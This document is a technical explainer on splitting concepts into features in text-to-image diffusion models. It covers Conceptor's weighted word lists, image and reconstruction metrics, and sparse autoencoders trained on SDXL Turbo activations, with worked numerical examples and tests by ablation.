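# Splitting Concepts into Features in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models, and Testing the Features by Ablation

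## How text-to-image diffusion models work, and what it means to split a concept into features

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX.1, is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps. A concept is anything a prompt can name and an image can show. The model stores what it has learned about a concept in vectors, which are long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Some researchers therefore try to rewrite these vectors as sums of simpler parts, called features. For example, in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) used a method called Conceptor to break down a picture that Stable Diffusion had generated for the word "snake" into two words, "twisted" and "gecko".

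Chefer and colleagues claim that the model puts a snake together from what it stores under the words "twisted" and "gecko". This is a stronger claim than saying that the picture looks like a twisted gecko, which anyone can check by eye. To understand what could count as evidence for it, we need to know how the model turns a prompt into a picture.

### From prompt to picture

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Stable Diffusion has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, some of them emojis or the names of celebrities. A lookup table gives each token a fixed vector, its word embedding. A text encoder, which is a separate network with frozen weights, then turns the embeddings into a new sequence of vectors that also reflect context. For example, "crane" gets different vectors in "construction crane" and "whooping crane".

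The picture begins as noise in a compressed representation, called the latent, rather than in pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then restores it, and ran the whole diffusion process on the compressed version. Most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people cannot perceive, and processing them at every step takes a lot of computation. An older model that worked on pixels took about five days on one A100 graphics processor to make 50,000 images. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder turns a 256 × 256 colour image into a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers per cell, one forty-eighth as many numbers as the original (Peebles and Xie, 2022, *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*).

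Training starts from finished pictures. For the latent $z$ of a training image, the training program draws random noise $\varepsilon$ and a step number $t$, and mixes the two:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 at $t=0$, the clean picture, to 0 at the last step $T$, pure noise. The denoising network $\varepsilon_\theta$ receives the mixture, the step number and the encoded prompt $C(p)$, and training adjusts its weights to lower

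$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, C(p))\|^2 \,\right]$$

The network is trained to predict the exact noise added to an image, given the noisy image, the noise level and the caption. The caption matters only to the extent that it improves this prediction. Training doesn't require the network to represent a concept such as snakes in a readable form, or even in one place, so any decomposition into features has to be done afterwards by a separate method.

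To generate an image, the program reverses the noising process. It starts with a latent of pure noise. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the latent, and a sampling rule subtracts part of the predicted noise. The slightly cleaner latent is the input to the next step. Rombach and colleagues give 25 to 1,000 steps as typical, while FLUX.1[schnell], the fast model that *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studies, needs only four. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels.

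In Stable Diffusion the prompt enters at every step through cross-attention. Each location of the latent grid supplies a query vector, and each token of the encoded prompt supplies a key and a value. Stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, with vectors of length $d$, they give

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The softmax converts how well one location's query matches each key into weights that sum to one, and the location receives the sum of the values multiplied by those weights. A patch where the snake's head is forming can therefore draw mostly on the "snake" token, while a background patch draws mostly on other tokens.

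Newer models often train on a slightly different target. Stable Diffusion 3, presented in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), mixes picture and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)z + t\varepsilon$, and trains the network to predict the velocity $\varepsilon - z$, the direction from picture to noise. The paper shows that this loss can be rewritten as the noise-prediction loss with different weights on the steps, so the account above still applies.

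### U-Nets, transformers and the residual stream

The denoising network comes in two main designs. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the latent grid through several resolutions and enlarges it again, with direct connections between the two halves. Its cross-attention layers sit at several of these resolutions, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains. A diffusion transformer works at a single resolution. Peebles and Xie cut the latent into square patches, turned each patch into a vector and ran the sequence through a stack of transformer blocks. With 2 × 2 patches, a 32 × 32 latent becomes 256 vectors. Image quality did not fall without the U-Net, and by 2025 diffusion transformers had replaced it in advanced models, according to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025).

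Esser and colleagues also changed how the model handles text. With cross-attention, the encoded prompt stays the same while the image forms. Stable Diffusion 3 keeps a text stream and an image stream, each with its own weights, and joins them to compute attention, so information flows both ways and the text vectors change from block to block. FLUX.1 has 19 blocks of this kind, followed by 38 that process both streams together. Someone looking for "snake" in an older Stable Diffusion model can search a fixed set of text vectors or the image side of the U-Net, but in FLUX.1 the text vectors change along with the image vectors. This difference matters because much of the research on features still uses the older models. Chefer and colleagues, for example, worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a finding about its word embeddings does not automatically hold for FLUX.1.

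An activation is the vector that a layer computes for one image location or text token at one denoising step. Inside a transformer block, each sublayer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. This vector is called the residual stream, and there is one for each image location or text token. Mazur and colleagues point out that, at a fixed denoising step, the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything that earlier sublayers have added. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract one term and let the network continue with the rest. U-Nets have similar shortcuts around their layers, which let Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) study the update of one U-Net layer, its output minus its input, in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*.

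### Guidance and the seed

Most generated images also depend on classifier-free guidance, a method by Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they withheld the condition (for a text-to-image model, the prompt) at random, so that one network learned to denoise both with it and without it. During generation the network runs both ways at every step, and the sampler combines the two predictions:

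$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\left[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, C(p)) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the missing prompt and $s$ for the guidance scale. At $s=1$ only the prompted prediction remains. Larger values push the picture away from what the model would draw unprompted, which improves individual images but reduces the variety among them. Chefer and colleagues used $s=7.5$.

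If removing a feature shifts the prompted prediction by $\delta$ and leaves the unprompted one unchanged, the combined prediction in the formula shifts by $s\delta$, or $7.5\delta$ at a scale of 7.5. If the removal shifts both predictions by $\delta$, the difference between them stays the same and the combined prediction shifts by only $\delta$. Two experiments on the same feature can therefore find effects of very different size because one intervenes only in the prompted pass and the other in both.

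The seed is a number that determines the random starting noise and any noise the sampler adds later. The same prompt with a new seed gives a different snake. Pictures with and without a feature are comparable only if they share a seed, and Chefer and colleagues kept the seed fixed when they removed words. A training run also has a seed, which sets the initial weights of the network being trained.

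### Writing a vector as a sum of features

A decomposition describes a vector $x$ inside the model as

$$x = \sum_i c_i f_i + e$$

Each $f_i$ is a feature, and its coefficient $c_i$ is its weight in this particular vector. A coefficient of zero means the feature is absent. The dictionary is the full set of available features, and the reconstruction error $e$ is the difference between the vector and the sum. Conceptor uses word embeddings as features. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct activations from a few active features, uses learned directions in activation space and usually adds a constant offset to the sum.

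Dictionaries usually have far more features than the vector has dimensions, so the coefficients are not unique. For example, in a plane with the features $f_1=(1,0)$, $f_2=(0,1)$ and $f_3=(1,1)$, the vector $(2,2)$ equals both $2f_1+2f_2$ and $2f_3$. Researchers usually choose the sparser decomposition, the one with fewer nonzero coefficients, which here is $2f_3$. This gives a shorter description, but it does not establish whether the network computes with $f_3$ or with $f_1$ and $f_2$.

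A decomposition can be judged by whether people can understand its features, whether the features together rebuild the original, and whether removing one changes the image. Chefer and colleagues call the first criterion meaningfulness and the second faithfulness. They also require robustness, meaning that different training images and a different random start should lead to much the same features. Ablation tests the effect of removing a feature by setting its coefficient to zero, keeping everything else fixed and comparing the images.

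Ablation is necessary even after success on the first two questions, because a feature can be present in a vector and have no effect on the picture. Ablation subtracts $c_i f_i$ from $x$. The effect depends on how strongly later layers respond to a change in the direction $f_i$, which can't be determined from the size of $c_i$. Mazur and colleagues show for a simplified, linear copy of FLUX.1 that one feature's contribution to a later one is the activity of the first multiplied by the sensitivity of the second to its direction. If the sensitivity is close to zero, the first feature contributes little even when it is very active. A feature that does affect the picture can also appear to have no effect when ablated, because other features carry the same information or because the remaining denoising steps restore what was removed.

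Conceptor describes a concept with 50 words. For a single picture, it tries removing them one at a time and leaves out those whose removal makes little difference. In the snake example, two words remained. The value of that result depends on how one measures "little difference".

### Measuring images and reconstructions

Chefer and colleagues measured it with CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained together to place a picture and its caption close together in one vector space. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, $a\cdot b/(\|a\|\|b\|)$. The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) gives versions for two images and for an image and a text. A higher score means the two are more alike, and the maximum is 1, or 100 in papers that multiply the score by 100. Similarities between images were generally high in *Diversity and Diffusion*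 (2023), around 0.70 to 0.90, so a score of 0.8 doesn't show that two images are unusually alike.

CLIP also misses differences that people see at once. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched two large image collections and found visibly different pairs with a CLIP similarity above 0.95. The pairs differed in orientation, number and viewpoint, among other things; one differed in whether a dog faces left or right. According to *RA-ClipScore* (2026), part of the problem is that CLIP compresses each image into a single vector and so loses local detail. Chefer and colleagues use the same 0.95 cut-off to count two images as the same, although with a different version of CLIP. Their decomposition could therefore have dropped a word as irrelevant if it only turned the snake's head around. In *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), CLIP's image-to-text similarity correlated only moderately with human quality ratings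 (r = 0.42), and it rose slightly over rounds of editing in which the human ratings fell by 44%.

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, is closer to a comparison of surface appearance. It passes both images through an image-classification network. At several layers, it scales each channel of the activations by a learned weight, computes the difference between the two images and averages it over all locations. The score is the sum over these layers (*AEROBLADE*, 2024). Despite its name, LPIPS is a distance, so lower means more alike and identical images score zero. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, fitted the channel weights to human judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. They kept the patches small, at 64 × 64 pixels, so that the meaning of the image would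 not influence the judgements. LPIPS can therefore be high when the only change is that the same snake lies a little further to the left.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced, compares two sets of images. A classification network called Inception turns every image into a vector of 2,048 numbers, and the formula uses only the means $\mu, \nu$ and covariance matrices $A, B$ of the two sets:

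$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu-\nu\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(A) + \mathrm{Tr}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left((A^{1/2}BA^{1/2})^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID is better. *FLD+* (2024) demonstrates that two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero even if they differ in other ways. Small samples also distort the score. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, for Gaussian data, the bias of the usual estimate can grow with the square of the number of dimensions and shrinks only in proportion to the number of images. They also cite a constructed example in which FID estimates from even 50,000 samples consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order. Chefer and colleagues computed FID for single concepts on 100 images each, and they trust the score over all 188 concepts more.

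FID also depends on the choice of reference images. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) increased the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generally improved the images' scores on a separate quality measure. FID improved against two collections of faces but got worse against three collections of mixed scenes and objects. Because FID describes whole sets of images, it cannot show whether one particular snake changed.

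Explained variance leaves images aside and compares activations $x_n$ with their reconstructions $\hat x_n$:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \|x_n-\hat x_n\|^2}{\sum_n \|x_n-\bar x\|^2}$$

A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always answering with the average $\bar x$. Mazur and colleagues use a similar fraction as an error, where lower is better. The score depends mostly on directions in which the activations vary a lot, whether or not the picture depends on them. Which of two methods scores higher can also depend on what is being rebuilt. Yeung and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder on raw activations from successive denoising steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and another mainly on the part of each activation that a linear prediction from the previous step misses. The first explained more of the raw activations (0.58 against 0.47), but the second explained more of the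 unpredicted part (0.31 against 0.18).

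## Describing a concept as a weighted mix of words

Conceptor started this line of research in 2023. Chefer and colleagues knew of no earlier work on how a text-to-image diffusion model represents concepts. For each concept, their method learns a list of 50 weighted words from the model's vocabulary.

### Training the mix

Stable Diffusion 2.1 first generates 100 images from a prompt for the concept. These images are the only training data, so the word list for "rapper" describes what the model draws for that prompt, whether or not real rappers look like that.

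Chefer and colleagues next shorten the vocabulary, because many of its roughly 50,000 tokens, such as punctuation marks, would explain nothing. They rank the tokens by their CLIP similarity to the mean training image and keep the top 5,000. They acknowledge that this filter is coarse and lets some meaningless tokens through, but it makes training fast enough to finish in 500 steps. It also excludes every other word from the mix, even one that the model ties closely to the concept.

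A small two-layer network then gives every remaining word a coefficient. It takes the word's embedding $w$, which has 1,024 numbers in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and returns a single number:

$$f(w) = \sigma(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 w))$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. The function $\sigma$, known as ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Because it comes last, no coefficient can be negative, and Conceptor can't describe a concept as "painter minus beret". The program multiplies each embedding by its coefficient and adds up the results for all $N$ words:

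$$w_N^* = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(w_i)\,w_i$$

The sum is a pseudo-token, an artificial word vector that replaces the concept's name in the prompt "a photo of a ...".

To find good coefficients, the program repeats Stable Diffusion's training task on the concept images, six at a time. The reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the usual noise-prediction loss, except that the prompt contains the pseudo-token.

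Training changes only the coefficient network and leaves Stable Diffusion's weights fixed. In 500 steps, the program processes at most 3,000 noised images, or about 30 versions of each original. It generates 20 validation images every 50 steps, and at the end it keeps the version of the network whose images were most similar to the concept images, as measured by CLIP.

The loss compares noise predictions, so it doesn't require the pseudo-token to resemble the concept's own embedding. The concept's own words may appear in the mix, as "medieval" does for "Medieval village life", and for a one-word concept the network could in principle put all the weight on that word. But Chefer and colleagues found that, on test images, the model predicts the noise better with the mix than with the concept's name. It did better still with a vector that they optimized without building it from words, but people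 can't interpret such a vector.

This complicates the claim that Conceptor reveals how the model represents a concept. Training finds a mix of words that serves the same purpose as the prompt "painter" and works slightly better, but this doesn't establish that the model combines the same words internally when it receives that prompt. Other tests are needed to support that claim.

### Cutting the list to 50 words

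The full sum can contain thousands of words, too many for anyone to read. For the final explanation, Conceptor keeps only the $n=50$ words with the highest coefficients $\alpha_i = f(w_i)$:

$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

The reconstruction loss uses the full sum $w_N^*$, while people read the short one, $w^*$. If the dropped words contributed a lot, the list would describe a different vector from the one that learned to denoise the images. A second loss keeps the two close:

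$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = 1 - \cos(w^*, w_N^*)$$

The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{sparsity}}$$

Take a toy vocabulary of three words with the embeddings $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ and the coefficients 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The full sum is $(0.7, 0.6)$. If we keep only the top two words, we get $(0.8, 0.5)$. The cosine of the angle between these vectors is

$$\frac{0.7\cdot 0.8 + 0.6\cdot 0.5}{\sqrt{0.85}\,\sqrt{0.89}} \approx 0.989$$

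so the sparsity loss is about 0.011. If the third coefficient were 0.4, the full sum would be $(0.4, 0.9)$ and the loss would rise to about 0.17. Training can lower it by shrinking the third coefficient. The example also shows that words can work against each other even though no coefficient is negative: the third word cancels part of the first.

The sparsity loss depends on how much the words outside the top few change the vector's direction, not on how many words are active. Suppose the third embedding were $(0.8, 0.5)$, still with the coefficient 0.1. The full sum would be $(0.88, 0.55)$, which points in the same direction as the weighted sum of the top two words, so the loss would be zero with all three words active. Even thousands of small coefficients would add nothing to the loss if they left the direction unchanged.

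Comparing only directions makes sense if direction carries most of a word's meaning. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that it does. The paper lists the nearest neighbours of "apple" among CLIP's token embeddings. By cosine similarity, they were "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg". By Euclidean distance, which also depends on length, they were unrelated tokens such as "altrin" and "samanthaprabhu".

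The vector's length still has some effect. Kim and colleagues studied Textual Inversion, a method that learns a free vector for a new concept from a few pictures. Its vectors often had lengths above 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary tokens. The text encoder adds information about a token's position in the prompt and then normalizes the result, so the position information almost disappears when the vector is very long. Images from such tokens tend to leave out other parts of the prompt, such as a santa hat on a dog. The free vectors also drifted away from related words, as when a learned token for a particular cat moved away from "cat" and "kitten". Conceptor limits this drift by building its vector from real words, but neither of its losses sets the vector's length.

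### Why a network sets the coefficients

A simpler design would adjust each coefficient directly as a separate number, but the coefficients would not be unique because there are 5,000 words and only 1,024 numbers in an embedding. Different sets of coefficients could produce the same pseudo-token and therefore the same reconstruction loss.

The network computes each word's coefficient from that word's embedding alone, so words with similar embeddings tend to get similar coefficients. For example, "apple" can't easily get a large weight while "apples" gets none. Chefer and colleagues describe this as replacing tens of thousands of unrelated unknowns with one mapping from the embedding space, so that training can use what CLIP has already learned about how words relate.

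They tested this and other design choices on 28 professions:

| Variant | CLIP similarity (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID per concept (lower is better) | Word diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 50 words | 87.0 | 0.45 | 108.0 | 69.7 |
| Coefficients learned directly | 78.0 | 0.55 | 142.9 | 75.9 |
| No sparsity loss | 80.3 | 0.52 | 146.4 | 73.2 |
| 10 words | 82.9 | 0.49 | 129.4 | 54.6 |
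| 100 words | 85.6 | 0.47 | 114.4 | 72.8 |
| 50 words chosen by CLIP similarity to the mean image | 80.1 | 0.51 | 130.9 | 66.3 |

Learning the coefficients directly lowers CLIP similarity by nine points, the largest drop in the table. The lists also become more diverse, meaning that a separate language model rates their words as less alike, as we would expect if the network gives related words similar weights. I would not rely much on the diversity column, because a list of random words would be diverse too, although Chefer and colleagues count diversity as a strength.

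Removing the sparsity loss lowers CLIP similarity to 80.3 and roughly doubles the standard deviation of the scores, from 5.5 to 11.6, even though this loss can add at most 0.002 to the total. Ten words are too few, while 100 work about as well as 50. The CLIP filter alone can't explain the result, because taking the 50 words nearest the mean image works much worse than learning the mix (last row).

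The CLIP scores slightly favour the method, because CLIP similarity was also used to choose which version of the network to keep. LPIPS and FID were not used in that choice, and the full method also scores best on both. None of the variants was trained on the whole vocabulary, so the table doesn't show how much cutting it to 5,000 words hurts the results.

If many mixes can do the same job, a second training run might produce a different list. Chefer and colleagues repeated the training twice, with new images and new random starting weights each time. For concrete concepts, an average of 8.0 of the top 10 words reappeared, and 29.0 of all 50. For abstract concepts, the figures were 7.2 and 25.7. These are averages over two comparisons with the original run, so they don't show how many words appeared in all three runs. The top words are fairly stable, but a word near the bottom of the list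 could easily be missing from the next run.

The choice of loss affects the words more. They also replaced the noise-prediction loss with one that compares the CLIP embeddings of the training image and the model's estimate of the clean image. "Painter" still gave Monet and Picasso. For "bird", the original loss gave words such as "teal", "beak", "dove", "quail" and "finch", and the new one gave "kingfisher", "bunting", "bluebird", "magpie" and "finch". Only "finch" appears in both printed lists. They conclude that the method is insensitive to the loss, which seems right for the painters but much less so for the birds.

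### Two word lists

For "rapper", Chefer and colleagues print the words Tupac, Drake, Khalifa, Weekend, Khaled, hood and hat. Most are performers' names. "Weekend" is presumably the singer The Weeknd, since they list it among the famous examples of the concept. For "Medieval village life", the words are caravan, peasant, medieval, countryside and farming, which describe parts of a scene rather than individuals.

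BLIP-2, an image-captioning model, summarized the same two sets of images as "man, hat, shirt" and "people, medieval clothing, village". Captions name what is visible, while Conceptor can also detect a resemblance to Tupac in a picture of no specific person and suggest social biases that are hard to spot in the images. Chefer and colleagues separately tested whether the words affect the picture by removing them.

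The lists also depend on the model. When Chefer and colleagues ran Conceptor on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a different text encoder from version 2.1, "president" again produced names of American presidents. But the ten words they print for "painter" are painting, watercolor, sketch, studio, pastels, artist, canvas, ladders, oilpainting and brush. Monet and Picasso, the first two words for version 2.1, are missing, and "ladders" would suit a house painter. They present this experiment as evidence that the method works on both models, and both models' lists are readable. But the finding that "painter" relies on famous artists is less secure as a general claim about Stable Diffusion.

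### The limit to single tokens

Each element of a Conceptor list is a single token, so a phrase such as "palm tree" can't be an element. People's full names are split up for the same reason, so the list for "movie star" includes "Marilyn" and "Monroe" as separate elements, each with its own coefficient.

Chefer and colleagues argue that context makes up for some of this, because tokens in a mix can take on meanings that they lack alone. In their example, the token "link" produces the video game character Link when used alone, but in the decomposition of "bridge" it adds a solid connection between the two sides of the bridge. This helps the method express complex concepts, but it makes the lists harder to interpret, since a word may not contribute its ordinary meaning to the picture.

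The words add up only at the input of the text encoder. The encoder then transforms the pseudo-token nonlinearly, together with the rest of the prompt, so a word with half the coefficient doesn't necessarily have half the effect.

Using only single tokens would be a bigger problem in newer models. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* that T5, a text encoder in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, splits about 32% of the words in a large set of image captions into several tokens. "Cube", for instance, becomes "cu" and "be". A Conceptor list built on T5's vocabulary could contain these pieces but not the word. A sum also loses the order of the tokens, so it couldn't distinguish "housework" from "workhouse", which consist of the same two tokens.

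### Word-based methods on newer models

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a Conceptor-style mix on Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 or a later model. One practical obstacle is that Stable Diffusion 3 has three text encoders, so a pseudo-token would need a vector for each. FLUX.2 instead uses a large language model as its text encoder.

Some evidence suggests that a word-based description could work on these models. Spingarn and colleagues replaced the encoded prompt with vectors that carry only each word's meaning and position. They computed each vector by averaging the word's encodings over unrelated sentences where it appeared in the same position. A vision-language model then compared the resulting images with those from the normal encoding. For most combinations of model and benchmark, it rated the simplified version as no worse in at least 65% of cases. The normal version scored 70%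 to 90% on the same measure.

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model that Conceptor explains, the simplified version was at least as good in only 0.2% of cases. Spingarn and colleagues infer that U-Nets depend heavily on the context that the encoder adds, while diffusion transformers recover much of the sentence structure themselves. If so, individual words may describe the input of newer models better than that of Stable Diffusion 2.1. However, the experiment kept the words in order, whereas Conceptor adds them into one vector.

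The closest successor is Concept Lancet, an image-editing method by Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Lancet*. It takes an existing vector $v$, either an encoded prompt or a noise prediction, and looks for coefficients $c$ that minimize

$$\|v - Dc\|^2 + \lambda\|c\|_1$$

The columns of $D$ are concept vectors, and the second term penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients. The method adds back the residual, the part not captured by the concepts, after the edit. To turn a cat into a dog, it replaces the "cat" column with a "dog" column and keeps the coefficient.

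Luo and colleagues avoid the single-token limit by averaging the encodings of about 30 short texts for each concept, so phrases such as "wearing sunglasses" get vectors too. Their full collection has 5,078 concepts, but for each image a vision-language model selects the few that seem relevant, such as "cat", "grass" and "sitting". This suits editing, but it would be a drawback in an explanation. The model would be unlikely to select "gecko" for a picture of a snake, and such unexpected links are the main attraction of Conceptor.

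Another related method, *CE-SDWV* (2025), uses a word vocabulary to erase concepts from the encoded prompt, and it also works on Stable Diffusion 3.5. It doesn't produce a weighted list of words that explains a concept. The four core operations of the interpretability toolkit *DreamReader* (2026) include sparse autoencoders but not word-based decomposition.

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (November 2026), Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu still cite Conceptor as the example of a word-based decomposition. They say such methods are limited by the need to train separately for each concept. Their alternative compresses the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium into 64 vectors and inserts them into a language model, which answers questions about the unfinished image. They trained it on about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 generated images. It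 answered more accurately than a larger vision-language model given the unfinished image itself.

This approach covers many concepts after one round of training, and its answers can be whole sentences. But the answers aren't weighted sums. An answer such as "dark green" has no coefficient that a researcher could set to zero, so ablation in the sense used here isn't possible. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) decomposes the activations of FLUX.1 into a weighted sum, but the terms are directions that a sparse autoencoder learns from the activations, not words.

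## Finding features in the model's internal activations

Conceptor can only use features that have a word in the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features from the model's activations, and people work out afterwards what each one responds to. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained SAEs on SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. They describe features that no single token names, such as one for the lower right part of faces, one for the left edge of the main object and one that is active mostly along the border of the image.

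Activations also give more detail. A Conceptor list has one coefficient per word for the whole concept, while an SAE feature can have a different coefficient at every image location and denoising step.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A network's neurons are its built-in units, and a researcher can read their values directly. But one neuron may be active in several unrelated contexts, which researchers call polysemanticity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* gives superposition as one possible cause, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using directions in activation space instead of single neurons.

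High-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions. Surkov and colleagues cite a theorem that a space with $d$ dimensions contains at least $\exp(d\epsilon^2/8)$ vectors of length 1 whose pairwise dot products are at most $\epsilon$. The activations they study have 1,280 dimensions. With $\epsilon=0.3$, that gives about 1.8 million directions, although only 1,280 can be exactly perpendicular. Because the directions overlap, each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of the others. Representing features this way works only if few are active at once, so researchers look for sparse decompositions.

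In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons are readable after all. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* describes a neuron in an early image classifier that was active for both cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V-shaped contour common to both. In a preliminary audit of a language model, he estimated that nearly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative values separately. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that this defines a single meaning too loosely. The audit did not cover diffusion models. If its result held there too, researchers could use the neurons themselves as a dictionary and would have less need to train one.

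### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of coefficients $c$, and the decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximation $\hat x$:

$$c = \sigma\big(W_e(x-b)+a\big), \qquad \hat x = W_d\,c + b$$

Training sets the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constant vectors $a$ and $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets most coefficients to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's decoder direction, the vector the feature adds to the reconstruction when active. The decoder therefore computes the weighted sum from the start of this reference and adds the offset $b$.

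Take activations with only two numbers and a dictionary of three features, $f_1=(1,0)$, $f_2=(0,1)$ and $f_3=(0.6,0.8)$. Let the offset be $b=(0.5,-0.5)$, let $a$ be zero, and let the encoder use the same three vectors as the decoder. For the activation $x=(1.8,1.1)$, the encoder first subtracts the offset, which leaves $(1.3,1.6)$. It then takes the dot product with each feature:

$$1.3, \qquad 1.6, \qquad 0.6\cdot1.3+0.8\cdot1.6=2.06$$

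Suppose that $\sigma$ keeps only the largest value, so $c=(0,0,2.06)$. The decoder computes

$$\hat x = 2.06\cdot(0.6,0.8)+(0.5,-0.5)=(1.736,\,1.148)$$

The reconstruction error is $(0.064,-0.048)$, and its squared length is 0.0064, so one feature has replaced two numbers almost perfectly. If $\sigma$ kept all three values, the result would be far off, at $(3.036,2.748)$, because $f_3$ would add again what $f_1$ and $f_2$ already supply. A real SAE can learn to avoid this double counting because its encoder and decoder have separate weights. Surkov and colleagues start the encoder and decoder with matching weights and then let training change each one.

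Ideally, training would minimize the squared error plus a penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients. Gradient-based training can't use that count, because a tiny change to a coefficient usually leaves the count unchanged. Researchers get around this in three main ways.

The L1 penalty uses a ReLU for $\sigma$ and adds $\lambda\sum_i|c_i|$ to the loss. This pushes weak coefficients to zero but also shrinks strong ones. In the example, if only $f_3$ is active, the best coefficient drops from 2.06 to $2.06-\lambda/2$, or 1.96 for $\lambda=0.2$. Doubling a decoder direction's length and halving its coefficient would halve that coefficient's penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, Mazur and colleagues reset every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step.

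TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, as in the example with $k=1$. It needs no penalty and doesn't shrink the coefficients that remain. But it gives a patch of empty sky the same number of features as a patch with a crowd in it.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and all others become zero. With every threshold at 1.8, JumpReLU gives the same result as TopK in the example, but another activation might have two active features or none, so the number can vary with the content. The thresholds are harder to train because the output jumps at the threshold, so training needs an approximate gradient there. The studies of image models below use TopK or L1.

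All three rules can leave dead features, whose coefficients are always zero. A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient to improve it, and part of the dictionary is wasted. Surkov and colleagues count a feature as dead if its coefficient has been zero for the last 10 million training examples. To give dead features a gradient, they add a second loss, with a weight of 1/32, in which the 256 dead features with the highest values must reconstruct the activation by themselves. They found no dead features at the end of training.

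### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo has a U-Net with 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt through cross-attention. To choose which blocks to train dictionaries on, Surkov and colleagues switched off one block at a time and judged the effect by eye on pictures from only five prompts. They picked the four blocks with the largest effect: down.2.1 in the half of the U-Net that shrinks the grid, mid.0 in the middle, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the half that enlarges it. Without down.2.1, the sizes, orientations and framing of objects changed. Most colours and textures seemed to come from up.0.1. The effects of the other two were subtler. The dictionaries therefore don't cover anything the other seven blocks do.

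Surkov and colleagues decompose each block's update, its output minus its input, to find out what each block contributes. The full output also contains everything that earlier layers have added, so a "tiger" feature found there might come from any of them. A feature of the update describes something that this block added. However, the dictionary misses information that passes through the block unchanged, even if later layers depend on it.

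The training data came from running SDXL Turbo in a single step on 1.5 million captions from LAION-COCO, a public collection. Each of the four blocks has a 16 × 16 grid of locations, so every image gives 256 vectors per block, and the full set gives 384 million per block. Each block has its own SAE with 5,120 features, four times the length of the vectors. All 256 locations share that SAE, so a feature for fur has the same decoder direction in the top left corner as in the centre.

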